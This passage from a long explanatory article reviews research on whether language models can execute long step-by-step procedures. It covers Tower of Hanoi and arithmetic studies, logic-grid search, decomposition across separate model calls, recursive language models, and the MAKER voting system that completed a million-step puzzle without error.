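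After critics suggested that the models had already memorized the Tower of Hanoi method, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping and again found that supplying instructions did not improve performance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the instructions describe a search that tries every legal move and backs up from dead ends. They do not identify the right move, so a model that followed them faithfully might have to try many more moves than the 24 in the solution.

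Khan and colleagues attribute the models' failures to the ban on running code. With Python, OpenAI's o4-mini solved a River Crossing puzzle with 20 pairs, although GPT-4o failed at it even with Python. Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to test the models' own reasoning, and that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. The ban limits what the results show about a complete AI system, but they are still a valid test of whether a model can carry out a long procedure in text.

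Khan and colleagues make a stronger point about accumulated errors. The Apple paper doesn't estimate how much accuracy would fall if models knew exactly what to do but occasionally slipped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results allow a rough estimate, since it was nearly perfect with five disks (31 moves). If "nearly perfect" means 95%, a constant error rate per move would still give about 66% accuracy with eight disks, whereas actual accuracy was close to zero. If the chance of a mistake rose in proportion to the number of moves already written, accuracy would be much closer to the actual result, at about 3%. But the first mistake would then typically come after move 100, and in the experiment it came much earlier.

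This suggests that each move gets harder as the number of disks grows, and not just as the list gets longer. The results of Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also suggest this, because they kept each answer short by asking for a few moves at a time. Models could also do better on small puzzles partly because they have memorized the solutions. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) raises this possibility and instead has models play move by move in a simulator that blocks illegal moves. The length of the list also matters, though. Raju and Netrapalli kept the number of disks at ten and relabelled them at random to rule out memorized solutions, and accuracy still collapsed as they asked for more moves. This is consistent with their account of noise in attention.

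In reply to another criticism, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always picked the most likely token. The model collapsed at eight disks, slightly earlier than with random sampling, which had given 18.2% at that size. Random token choices therefore did not cause the collapse. Errors could still have accumulated, because a model can also make a mistake when it picks its most likely token.

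Khan and colleagues also object that the paper gives no confidence intervals. If a model solves 50% of 25 attempts, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so small gaps between models on medium-sized puzzles are weak evidence that one model is better. Zero successes in 25 attempts is more informative, because that result would be very unlikely if the true accuracy were above about 12%.

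In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, takes the Apple results as a serious blow to hopes of general intelligence from such models, but concedes that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. Failure at that size is therefore poor evidence that a solver cannot reason at all, and better evidence that it needs some way to catch its mistakes.

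### Arithmetic procedures that leave nothing to plan

A more direct way to test execution is to write out every step in the prompt. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, did this with 55,000 arithmetic procedures and 15 open models, from 1.5 billion parameters to the 1.1 trillion of Kimi K2.5. Each procedure starts from two numbers and combines earlier values by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. A short example, starting from S1 = 6 and S2 = 3, looks like this:

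| Step | Instruction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S3 = S1 + S2 | 9 |
| 2 | S4 = S3 − S2 | 6 |
| 3 | S5 = S4 / S2 | 2 |
| 4 | S6 = S5 × S3 | 18 |
| 5 | S7 = S6 − S4 | 12 |

The model has to return the last value. On average, its first answer was right 63% of the time with 5 steps and 20% with 95. Accuracy fell by a further 23.85 percentage points when steps could use values from up to seven steps back instead of only the previous step. In the example, step 5 needs S4, so the model must find a value that is no longer the latest. Index hints and signposts eased this same difficulty in small transformers.

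The averages do not show how fast any one model's errors accumulate. If every problem had the same constant error rate per step, average accuracy would have fallen from 63% at 5 steps to about 0.015% at 95. It fell only to 20% because the average mixes easy problems and strong models with hard problems and weak ones. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on procedures that only add or only subtract than on those that only multiply or only divide. Mistral 7B and Olmo 3 7B had such low accuracy at the start that it could not fall much further, while Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, two of the largest models, each lost more than 55 points between 5 and 95 steps.

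Panda and colleagues also looked at how the answers went wrong.

- **Missing answers.** The share of replies with an answer in the required format fell by about 25 points between the shortest and longest procedures. For one small DeepSeek model, it fell by 61.
- **Premature answers.** gpt-oss-120b often answered almost at once, without writing the intermediate steps. Some other models also gave an answer early in a very long reply, but only after working through the steps, so an early answer does not always mean skipped work.
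- **Under-executed procedures.** As the procedures grew longer, models more often wrote fewer steps than the prompt required. For Qwen3-4B, the share of replies with exactly the right number of steps fell by 54 points.

Models rarely followed a wrong first answer with a right one. Counting a reply as correct if any of its answers was right raised average accuracy by only 0.03 points. This measure covers only answers in the final format, so models could still have corrected mistakes in their reasoning before answering.

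Some models give no answer or list fewer steps than the procedure requires, which shows that they stop following it. Small arithmetic slips alone would produce a complete list of steps with a wrong number in it. But software counts the steps by looking for the word "Step" followed by a number, so a model that carried out several steps in one line could appear to have skipped some.

The scoring also makes some procedures harder. Answers must match the reference to three decimal places, but repeated multiplication produces numbers above 10¹⁹⁰, so a model can follow every instruction and still fail by getting one digit wrong. With decimal inputs, even a correct hand calculation might not match the reference program's rounding. The addition and subtraction results are a cleaner test of whether models can follow instructions. Panda and colleagues tested each configuration once, and their figures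 do not describe the best systems of 2026 because the study included no commercial frontier models.

### Searching for the solution to a logic grid

Panda and colleagues' procedures give every next step, and a simple rule determines each move in the Tower of Hanoi, but logic grid puzzles can require search with backtracking. Lin and colleagues measured how much of this search their puzzles need by counting how often Z3, a standard logic solver, reached a contradiction while solving them.

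Larger ordinary models were better at small puzzles but not at those that need a lot of search. In early 2025, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 solved 24.9% of all the puzzles, and the 405-billion-parameter version solved 32.6%. On puzzles with between a million and ten billion ways to fill in the grid, each version solved 1.5%.

Longer reasoning helped much more. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote about 5,300 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle, roughly ten times as many as GPT-4o, and solved 71.4% of the puzzles, compared with GPT-4o's 31.7%. It used about 400 tokens per contradiction on puzzles with up to about 20 contradictions. Above 30, the amount of reasoning levelled off even though the puzzles kept getting harder. This resembles the shrinking effort that Shojaee and colleagues saw, since in both cases the models stopped adding reasoning when the puzzles needed more. Neither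 study shows why. The cause could be how training rewarded long answers, or the models may have reached the point where more text no longer helped.

Asking GPT-4o to check its own answers did little to improve them. When Lin and colleagues told it that its answer might be wrong and asked it to look for mistakes, its score rose from 31.7% to 33.0%, then fell to 32.1% after a second check. Even when they told it whether each answer was right, it reached only 34.8%. GPT-4o therefore missed mistakes and usually could not fix them even when told about them.

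Keeping track of the possibilities seems to be a large part of the difficulty. *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026) reports that players' final accusations in a detective game were nearly always correct when they had a tool that kept a table of the remaining possibilities.

### Models released since the dispute

Models have clearly passed some of the 2025 limits. By June 2026, the best listed scores on Lin and colleagues' original puzzles were above 90%, and several models could multiply nine-digit numbers in a small informal test. Scores on larger puzzles are less complete. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Checker Jumping and Sudoku. Accuracy was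 high on small puzzles and then dropped sharply, often by more than 50 points, at a size that depended on the task. More reasoning did not reliably help, and doing well on one kind of puzzle did not mean doing well on another.

Utsho and colleagues take a sudden drop as a sign that a model relies on brittle pattern matching, since they expect true algorithmic reasoning to decline gradually. But a sound method with a small, constant error rate per move would also produce a sudden drop, because the number of moves doubles with every disk. A solver with 99.9% accuracy per move would succeed 88% of the time with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12, according to a formula given in their paper. Distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring whether accuracy per move changes with the size of the puzzle.

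None of these puzzle studies includes GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the Claude models of late 2026. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested several of these models in October 2026 on engineering calculations, which are much shorter than a ten-disk puzzle but also depend on a chain of intermediate results. Some problems asked about a steel beam under load and others about a spinning turbine disk. In about half of them, the stated load or speed was physically impossible because the beam would collapse or the disk would burst first, so the correct response was to say that the problem could not be solved.

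| Model | Solvable problems solved | Impossible beams rejected | Impossible disks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 of 38 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 37 of 38 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38 of 38 | 15 of 20 | 17 of 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 34 of 38 | 3 of 20 | 18 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38 of 38 | 1 of 20 | 9 of 18 |

Gemini 4 Argon scored low on beams mostly because it returned no answer to 15 problems, usually after running out of time. Claude Opus 5 did answer, and it calculated the limits precisely when asked for them separately, but in some replies it wrote that the load was above the limit and still labelled the problem "solved". On a new set of designs, Opus 5 rejected every impossible one when asked only whether the load or speed could be reached, including designs that it accepted when asked for a full solution.

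These results bear on the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles of 2025, where Lawsen assumed that models lost marks for correctly recognising that no solution existed. A wrong list of moves does not show whether a model recognised this, because Opus 5 could judge a task impossible and still answer it. A reply that a puzzle is impossible is not reliable evidence either. In tests by Khan and colleagues, o4-mini without tools sometimes replied that five pairs could not cross in a boat for three, although they can. A fair test needs a separate question about whether a solution exists, and some solvable puzzles to identify models that too readily call a puzzle impossible.

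## Splitting a problem across separate model calls

Decomposed execution splits a problem across several model calls instead of using one long chain of thought, in which each step can draw on everything written so far. One call reads the problem and proposes subtasks, fresh calls solve them, and another call combines the answers. An ordinary program passes the text between calls.

To compute 4,738 × 6,251, the planning call could split 6,251 by place value, as in long multiplication. Four more calls would then each receive one multiplication.

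| Subtask | Result |
|---|---|
| 4,738 × 6,000 | 28,428,000 |
| 4,738 × 200 | 947,600 |
| 4,738 × 50 | 236,900 |
| 4,738 × 1 | 4,738 |

The combining call adds the four results and gets 29,617,238. Since each multiplication call receives only its own numbers, an error in one cannot affect the others, and all four can run at the same time. But the combining call receives only the results, so it cannot check a partial product against the digits it came from, as a model can in a chain of thought.

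### Four places where errors enter

The final answer can be wrong even if every call follows its instructions perfectly.

| Where the error enters | What goes wrong | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the split | The plan uses 6,000 + 200 + 50 and leaves out the 1 | 29,612,500 |
| Passing on context | One call receives 4,738 × 6 and returns 28,428, but nothing tells the combining call that the 6 stands for 6,000 | 1,217,666 |
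| Solving a subtask | One call drops a carry and returns 847,600 for 4,738 × 200 | 29,517,238 |
| Combining the answers | The last call drops a carry while adding four correct products | 28,617,238 |

If the plan omits the 1, or the combining call's prompt doesn't specify that the 6 means 6,000, the final answer will be wrong even though all the arithmetic is correct. Repeating the multiplications and voting on the results would not help, because 4,738 × 6 is 28,428 every time. Repetition can fix a dropped carry if the model usually gets that step right.

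Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, analyse similar errors in systems that cut a long document into chunks. They write the share of the ideal score that such a system keeps as a product:

ρ_system = ρ_task × ρ_aggregator × ρ_model.

ρ_task is the share of the ideal score that would remain if every call did its part perfectly, so it falls when the split separates information that belongs together. Mistakes in combining the results lower ρ_aggregator, and mistakes on individual chunks lower ρ_model. If each factor is 0.95, the system keeps about 86% of the ideal score.

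A good plan can prevent some of the loss. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, and the chunks are [3, 8, 9] and [5, 7, 12]. If each call returns the second-smallest number in its chunk, the combining call receives only 8 and 7, so it cannot find the right answer, 5. If each call returns its two smallest numbers, the combining call has what it needs to find 5. In the system that Xu and colleagues built, a Qwen model writes such instructions, and they worked better than a simple prompt that had each call solve its chunk in isolation.

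Xu and colleagues also prove that splitting outperforms a single call on long enough inputs if the single model's loss, −log ρ, grows faster than linearly with length while the loss per chunk stays below a fixed limit. If per-step accuracy stays constant at p, the loss over t steps is −t·ln p, which grows only linearly, so splitting the task would gain nothing. The argument for splitting therefore depends on models making more errors per step as their context grows, as Sinha and colleagues found with running sums.

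On inputs of 128,000 tokens, splitting the input into chunks helped models find the number with a given rank, answer questions and write summaries. It made little difference when they looked up a stored value, and it hurt their ability to identify an unnamed character in a script, which requires connecting clues from the whole text. Very small chunks could also lower scores. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.63 with chunks of 16,000 tokens and 0.55 with chunks of 2,000.

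### Early methods with human-written splits

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou, Schärli and colleagues used a few examples to show a model how to break a problem into a list of simpler ones. The model then solved these in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. The separation is only partial, because later prompts still contain the earlier answers.

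"Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models" tested the method on SCAN, in which a model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into actions such as JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. In SCAN's length test, the commands require longer action sequences than those in the training set. The GPT-3 model code-davinci-002 got 99.7% right with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with chain of thought. Both prompts contained 14 translation examples of the same kind, which people had chosen to cover everything the commands can mean. The least-to-most method added eight examples of how to break up a long command. The model could therefore break up new and longer commands, but it used a method that people had worked out.

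The model made only 13 mistakes on the length test. In seven of them it treated "after" as "and", so it translated both halves of the command correctly but put them in the wrong order. Combining was also the weak point when the model had to join the last letters of the words in a list. On lists of 12 words, least-to-most prompting reached 74.0% accuracy and chain of thought 31.8%. Most of the least-to-most errors came from dropping or adding a letter while joining, and very few from picking the wrong letter.

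*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives each kind of subtask its own prompt. One model call writes the next subtask, and a program sends it to the right prompt and returns the answer. The system can further split a subtask that is still too hard. To reverse a long list, for example, it halves the list until the pieces have about three items, reverses each piece and joins the pieces in the opposite order.

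As a control, Khot and colleagues wrote out the same procedure as a single chain of thought. When the task was to pick out the letter at a given position in each of several words, separate calls stayed close to 100% accuracy as the number of words grew, while the single chain was less accurate and got worse. The single chain failed on list reversal, which they attribute to an overly long and convoluted prompt. This comparison is better evidence for separate calls than the SCAN result, because both versions followed the same human-written steps. It still doesn't isolate the effect of a shorter context, since a separate prompt also has room for more examples of a difficult subtask.

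Some of the benefit of an extra call can have little to do with reasoning. Khot and colleagues added a call that only extracted the final answer from a finished chain of thought, and accuracy on a set of school word problems rose from 36% to 50.6%. Previously, the software had found the answer by searching for a fixed phrase, which the model did not always write.

In *Recursion of Thought*, Lee and Kim (2023) trained models to open new contexts themselves. When the model reaches a subproblem, it writes a marker, and the software starts a new context that contains only that subproblem. The answer later replaces the marker. For 408 + 351, the model can open one context for 8 + 1 and another for 40 + 35, which opens contexts for 0 + 5 and 4 + 3.

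A finetuned GPT-3 with a context of 2,048 tokens learned to add 48-digit numbers and multiply 16-digit ones almost perfectly, even though the full working can run to tens of thousands of tokens. A transformer with 536,000 parameters could multiply 32-digit numbers. Small models trained to write out the whole working in one context were also nearly perfect when it fit. Splitting the work across separate contexts therefore let models solve larger problems but did not make them more reliable on small ones.

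People again decided how to split the problem, this time through training examples based on school arithmetic. Training on 8-digit multiplication did not generalize to 16 digits. Lee and Kim also tried prompting GPT-3 instead of training it, but could not get satisfactory accuracy. They estimate that accuracy on each subproblem must exceed 99.9%, because one problem can contain thousands of subproblems.

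### Hiding the rest of the text during training

Separate contexts can also change which rule a model learns. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer transformers to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. In add(square(double(2)), 1), doubling gives 4, squaring gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One model saw the full text of the run at every step, as in a chain of thought. The other saw only the current subproblem and the answers returned to it. Both trained on the same runs, and a program written by the researchers split each expression into subproblems. The table gives accuracy by run length, with the training limit set to 1.

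| Length of run | Separate contexts | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Most subproblems in a long run are no larger than those in training, so the model with separate contexts rarely has to process anything new. It lost accuracy on the longest runs, where some of the individual contexts were also longer than any in its training. This may also be why Lee and Kim's models failed on longer multiplications, since 16-digit factors make the top-level context itself unlike those in training.

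The model with the full text could in principle have done just as well. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer reading everything can pick out the current subproblem and apply the same rule, with a fixed number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters. On familiar problems this costs little. If a rule takes k bits to describe and fits n random training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error is at most

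(k·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

Reading the full text raises k by about a constant factor, so enough data makes up for it.

The bound does not cover problems from outside the training distribution. On those problems, seeing the full text hurts a model if the text contains a simpler rule that happens to fit the training data. Yang and colleagues planted such rules. In one training set, a value computed deep inside each run always equalled the final answer. Both models were perfect in-distribution. When the test broke this link, the model with the full text got 7.0% right and gave the planted value 92.7% of the time. The other model, which could not see that value, got 87.3% right. Hiding text can therefore prevent shortcuts in small models trained on one task, but large language models learn from far more varied text and may not take the same shortcuts.

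### One call against several at equal cost

Several calls usually write more text than one, and the extra text alone can raise accuracy. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, therefore gave one call and several calls the same total budget of reasoning tokens. They used four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families and two sets of questions that require several facts in a row. In two of the designs, a planning call chose the split, and other calls then solved the subtasks either in sequence or in parallel. In a third, called debate, two calls each answered the whole question and criticised each other's answers. These are the average accuracies:

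| Reasoning tokens allowed | One call | Subtasks in sequence | Subtasks in parallel | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

With a budget of 100 tokens, no design produced useful reasoning. With larger budgets, a single call had the highest average. At 10,000 tokens, debate and two other designs that gave the whole question to several calls came within a point of the single call, but the two designs that split the question stayed about three to four points behind. This suggests that splitting the question caused the loss, since using several calls did little harm by itself. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had found a gap of about the same size in 2023.

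Tran and Kiela explain the gap with a result from information theory. Let C be the full context, M the messages that calls write from it, and Y the correct answer. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. But the inequality describes an ideal reader, and a real model may do better with a short, clean message than with a long, confusing text.

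Their tests with damaged inputs support this qualification. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, a single call still did better than a sequence of separate calls for the subtasks. At 70%, the sequence did better. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single call's lead but did not remove it.

The wrong answers show two of the four kinds of error. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single call got 124 questions right that the sequence got wrong, and the sequence got 72 right that the single call got wrong. In 23 of the 124, the sequence wrote the correct answer in its reasoning but did not give it as the final answer, which is a failure to combine. Its calls also named nearly twice as many people, places and things as the single call, and often drifted from the conditions in the question, possibly because they no longer worked from the whole question.

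These questions need only a few steps, so the comparison does not show what happens over hundreds of steps. The budget was also an upper limit, and the single call often used less of it than the others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) describes the broader question of when coordinated calls beat one strong model with tools as empirically open.

### Recursive language models

Many recent systems let the model decide how to split the problem. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store the input as a variable in a Python session instead of placing it in the model's context. The model sees the input's length and a short extract, then writes code that can search the input, cut it up and call a model on each piece. For example, to count how many of several thousand questions are about a person, it can write a loop that sends 100 questions at a time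 to a fresh model call for labelling, then add up the labels in Python.

Zhang and colleagues compared different depths of recursion. At depth 0, the model can run code but not call other models. At depth 1, its code can call ordinary models, and at greater depths, the models it calls can also run code and call other models. OOLONG is a labelling and counting task like the one above, OOLONG-Pairs has questions about pairs of entries, and CodeQA has questions about collections of program files. Some CodeQA inputs were too long for a direct call, which lowered the scores in the top row.

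| | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | GPT-5, CodeQA | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 44.0 | 0.1 | 24.0 | 36.0 | 20.0 |
| Depth 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 43.5 | 66.0 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 26.0 | 54.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 58.0 | 32.0 | 44.0 |

On CodeQA, most of the improvement came from running code, and Qwen3-Coder did worse with every added level of calls. Zhang and colleagues attribute its trouble at greater depths to its frequent syntax errors, which recur in the calls it makes. On OOLONG, GPT-5 needed the extra calls because code alone can only match keywords, which doesn't identify what a question is about. GPT-5 cost an average of $0.43 per OOLONG task at depth 1, compared with $0.14 in a direct call. OOLONG has only 50 tasks and OOLONG-Pairs 20, so small differences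 in score mean little.

*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) compared recursive calls with a version in which the model revises its own code without making recursive calls. On inputs of at least 131,000 tokens, most of the gain over the plain model came from using code to process the input, and recursion added little. That fits the CodeQA results but not GPT-5's results on OOLONG-Pairs, where the score rose from 43.9 without recursive calls to 76.0 with three levels of them.

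In theory, the depth to which calls can nest should matter a great deal. According to *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), if the context can grow only polynomially in n, an ordinary chain of thought can solve only problems in P, while calls nested to any depth can solve every problem solvable in exponential time. With a fixed number of levels, recursion offers no advantage over a single context that the model keeps summarising. Like the other theorems about transformers, this one describes what a model could do with suitable weights.

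In a small reproduction, existing models handled extra depth badly. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, ran 20 examples per condition, once each.

| | Direct call | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, finding a hidden number | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |

DeepSeek's large gain is misleading because, as Wang notes in an appendix, the direct call had found the answers but did not write them in the required format. Kimi K2, which had no such problem, lost more than 26 points at depth 1. In the search for a hidden number, DeepSeek's average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds in a direct call to 344.5 seconds at depth 2. When asked for the "special magic numbers" in a text, the system answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics (2, 8, 20 and so on), apparently no longer using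 the text it was supposed to search.

The clearest evidence on whether the model or the researchers should choose the split comes from LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems with interdependent parts. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 alone, then as a recursive system that chose its own split, and then with their own hints on how to decompose the problems.

| Percentage solved | Overall | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
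|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Recursive, own split | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

When the model chose how to split the problems itself, it solved far fewer of them in mathematics and computer science than GPT-5.2 alone. With the hints, it reliably drew a graph of each problem, solved the nodes in separate calls and did better than GPT-5.2 alone in every subject. Since the same model solved the subtasks with and without the hints, finding the right split must have been a large part of the difficulty in mathematics and computer science. But the hints may also have helped in other ways, and GPT-5.2 alone did not receive them. The high scores in logic and chess may come more from running code than from splitting.

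Models can learn to split problems better. On OOLONG, a worked example in the prompt improved GPT-5's initial split and its final score, even when the example came from an unrelated task. Zhang and colleagues also finetuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 runs in which Qwen3-Coder had managed the calls on other tasks. Qwen3-8B's scores as a recursive system rose by a median of 28% across the four main tests, and it made fewer mistakes managing its calls.

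## A million-step test of minimal subtasks with voting

Splitting a problem into separate calls creates more places for errors, but it also makes each call cheap enough to repeat. If a subtask has a single right answer in a fixed format, a program can send the same prompt several times and compare the replies. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this voting to each step of the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The system, MAKER, made all 1,048,575 moves without an error using OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model. Reasoning models that wrote the whole solution in one call had failed at about eight disks. Most of the researchers work at Cognizant, which sells AI services and so has a commercial interest in the result.

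### One call for each move

Each prompt contains only the rules of the puzzle, a procedure for solving it, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, and the program copies that position into the next prompt.

The procedure works for any even number of disks:

- If the previous move did not move disk 1, the smallest, move disk 1 to the next peg (or from the third peg back to the first).
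- If the previous move did move disk 1, make the only legal move that leaves disk 1 where it is.

With two disks, this takes three moves. The lists show the disks on each peg from bottom to top.

| Move | Disk moved before | What the procedure requires | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | [2, 1], [ ], [ ] |
| 1 | None | Disk 1 to the next peg | [2], [1], [ ] |
| 2 | Disk 1 | The only other legal move: disk 2 to the third peg | [ ], [1], [2] |
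| 3 | Disk 2 | Disk 1 to the next peg | [ ], [ ], [2, 1] |

The model therefore has nothing to plan. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the procedure to separate execution from the insight needed to find a method. They say that models usually suggest this procedure when nobody provides one. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an account for a general audience, also describes the task as executing "a known plan". It proposes similar systems for hospitals, factories and governments, where somebody would first have to write such a plan. Meyerson and colleagues add that narrow calls to small models would be easier to audit and control, but they did not test this.

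This procedure is also easier to follow than the recursive one in Shojaee and colleagues' prompts, which requires the model to remember which smaller stack it is moving and why. But an easy rule does not prevent the collapse in a single call. The models that Raju and Netrapalli tested on this puzzle collapsed even though they had a rule that determines which disk to move from the move number alone.

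### The chance of a flawless run

For each move, the program collects replies until one answer leads every other by k votes. An answer consists of the move and the new position, and two replies count as the same only if they match exactly. The full run used k = 3, so the program stops after three replies if they are identical and makes more calls if they are not.

Suppose that each reply is right with probability p, and that all wrong replies are identical, which is the worst case. One way for the right answer to win is the sequence right, right, wrong, right, right, which has probability p⁴(1 − p). If we swap right and wrong, the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)⁴p. The first sequence is (p / (1 − p))³ times as likely as the second. The same ratio holds for every winning sequence and its mirror image, because the winner always finishes exactly three votes ahead. For a general margin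 k, the odds in favour of the right answer are therefore (p / (1 − p))^k, so

P(one step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

If all s steps have the same accuracy and errors are independent, then

P(all steps right) = (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s).

For the 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle, this gives:

| Per-step accuracy | Margin of 2 | Margin of 3 | Margin of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
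| 0.99 | About 0 | 34% | 99% |
| 0.9 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

Even with a per-step accuracy of only 0.9, a margin of 8 would bring the chance of a flawless run to 98%.

The margin k needed for a fixed chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s. When failure is unlikely, its probability is about s · ((1 − p) / p)^k. At p = 0.99, raising k by one divides this probability by 99, so the task can have 99 times as many steps with about the same chance of failure.

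The number of calls grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. Each vote increases the right answer's lead by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so a decision takes about k / (2p − 1) votes, which is barely more than k when p is near one. The total is about s·k / (2p − 1), which grows in proportion to s·ln s. Since the votes on one step can run at the same time, the running time can grow in proportion to s alone.

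### When each call makes several moves

The model must generate more moves in total if each call returns m moves instead of one. The whole list is right with probability p^m, and lists with different mistakes count as different answers in the vote. Meyerson and colleagues count only votes for the right list and the most common wrong one, and find that the number of moves the model must generate rises by a factor of 1 / p^(m−1). At p = 0.99, this factor is 2.7 for lists of 100 moves and about 23,000 for lists of 1,000. If each call had to solve the whole puzzle, two calls would practically never return the same answer.

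The paper concludes that subtasks should be as small as possible, but its formula only weakly supports reducing them to one move. At p = 0.99, lists of ten moves raise the cost by just 9%. The cost rises steeply only when a list is longer than the typical run between errors, 1 / (1 − p), or 100 moves here. In the formula, a ten-move call also costs ten times as much as a one-move call, but both need the instructions only once, so calls with several moves could be cheaper in practice. The better argument for single moves is that models make more mistakes as their context fills up, which the formula leaves out.

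### From calibration to the full run

Before paying for a million moves, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on random positions from the puzzle. These are some of the estimates in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, with the margin and cost for a 95% chance of a flawless run:

| Model | Errors per 1,000 moves | Margin needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 1.8 | 3 | $9,400 |
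| gpt-4.1-mini | 2.2 | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.8 | 6 | $1,700 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 183.9 | 12 | $71,200 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 357.1 | 29 | $41,900 |

The experiment used gpt-4.1-mini instead of the cheaper gpt-oss-20b because OpenAI's service was more dependable. Llama 3.2 3B got every sampled move wrong, so voting could not have helped it. A model's error rate stayed about the same however many disks the puzzle had, whereas the single-call results suggested that each move became harder as the number of disks grew.

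At 2.2 errors per 1,000 moves, gpt-4.1-mini would make about 2,300 mistakes over the whole puzzle without voting. With a voting margin of three, the formula gives a 98.9% chance of no mistakes, using roughly 3.2 million calls.

MAKER also discards suspicious replies before they count as votes and requests new ones, a step Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. In the full run, the program rejected replies longer than 750 tokens. It also rejected replies in the wrong format, which an earlier version had tried to repair. Roughly one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter replies. In one reply of 2,048 tokens, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 lay on top of it, then reasoned in circles about which of three supposedly legal moves was the only legal one.

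The format check also requires the new position to contain each of the 20 disks exactly once, so it catches any reply in which the model loses or duplicates a disk while copying the lists. The check is a small piece of ordinary code with some knowledge of the puzzle built in.

The flawless result comes from a single run, so the system's reliability is uncertain. Zero errors in about a million decisions is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true error rate of three per million, and at that rate only one run in twenty would be flawless. The voting is more reassuring, because the number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the first three rounds, as the theory predicts. A weaker rule, in which the first answer to collect three votes wins, would also have chosen every move correctly.

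### Errors that repeat

The formula assumes that every step has the same accuracy. Suppose instead that ten of the million steps have p = 0.4 and the model never fails on the others. Average accuracy is then above 99.999%, and the formula would predict near-certain success if given that average. But if the wrong replies agree, a vote with a margin of three gets each of the ten steps right only 1 / (1 + 1.5³) = 23% of the time, and gets all ten right in about one of every 2.6 million runs. Wider margins make this worse, and with a margin of ten the chance of getting one such step right falls to 1.7%.

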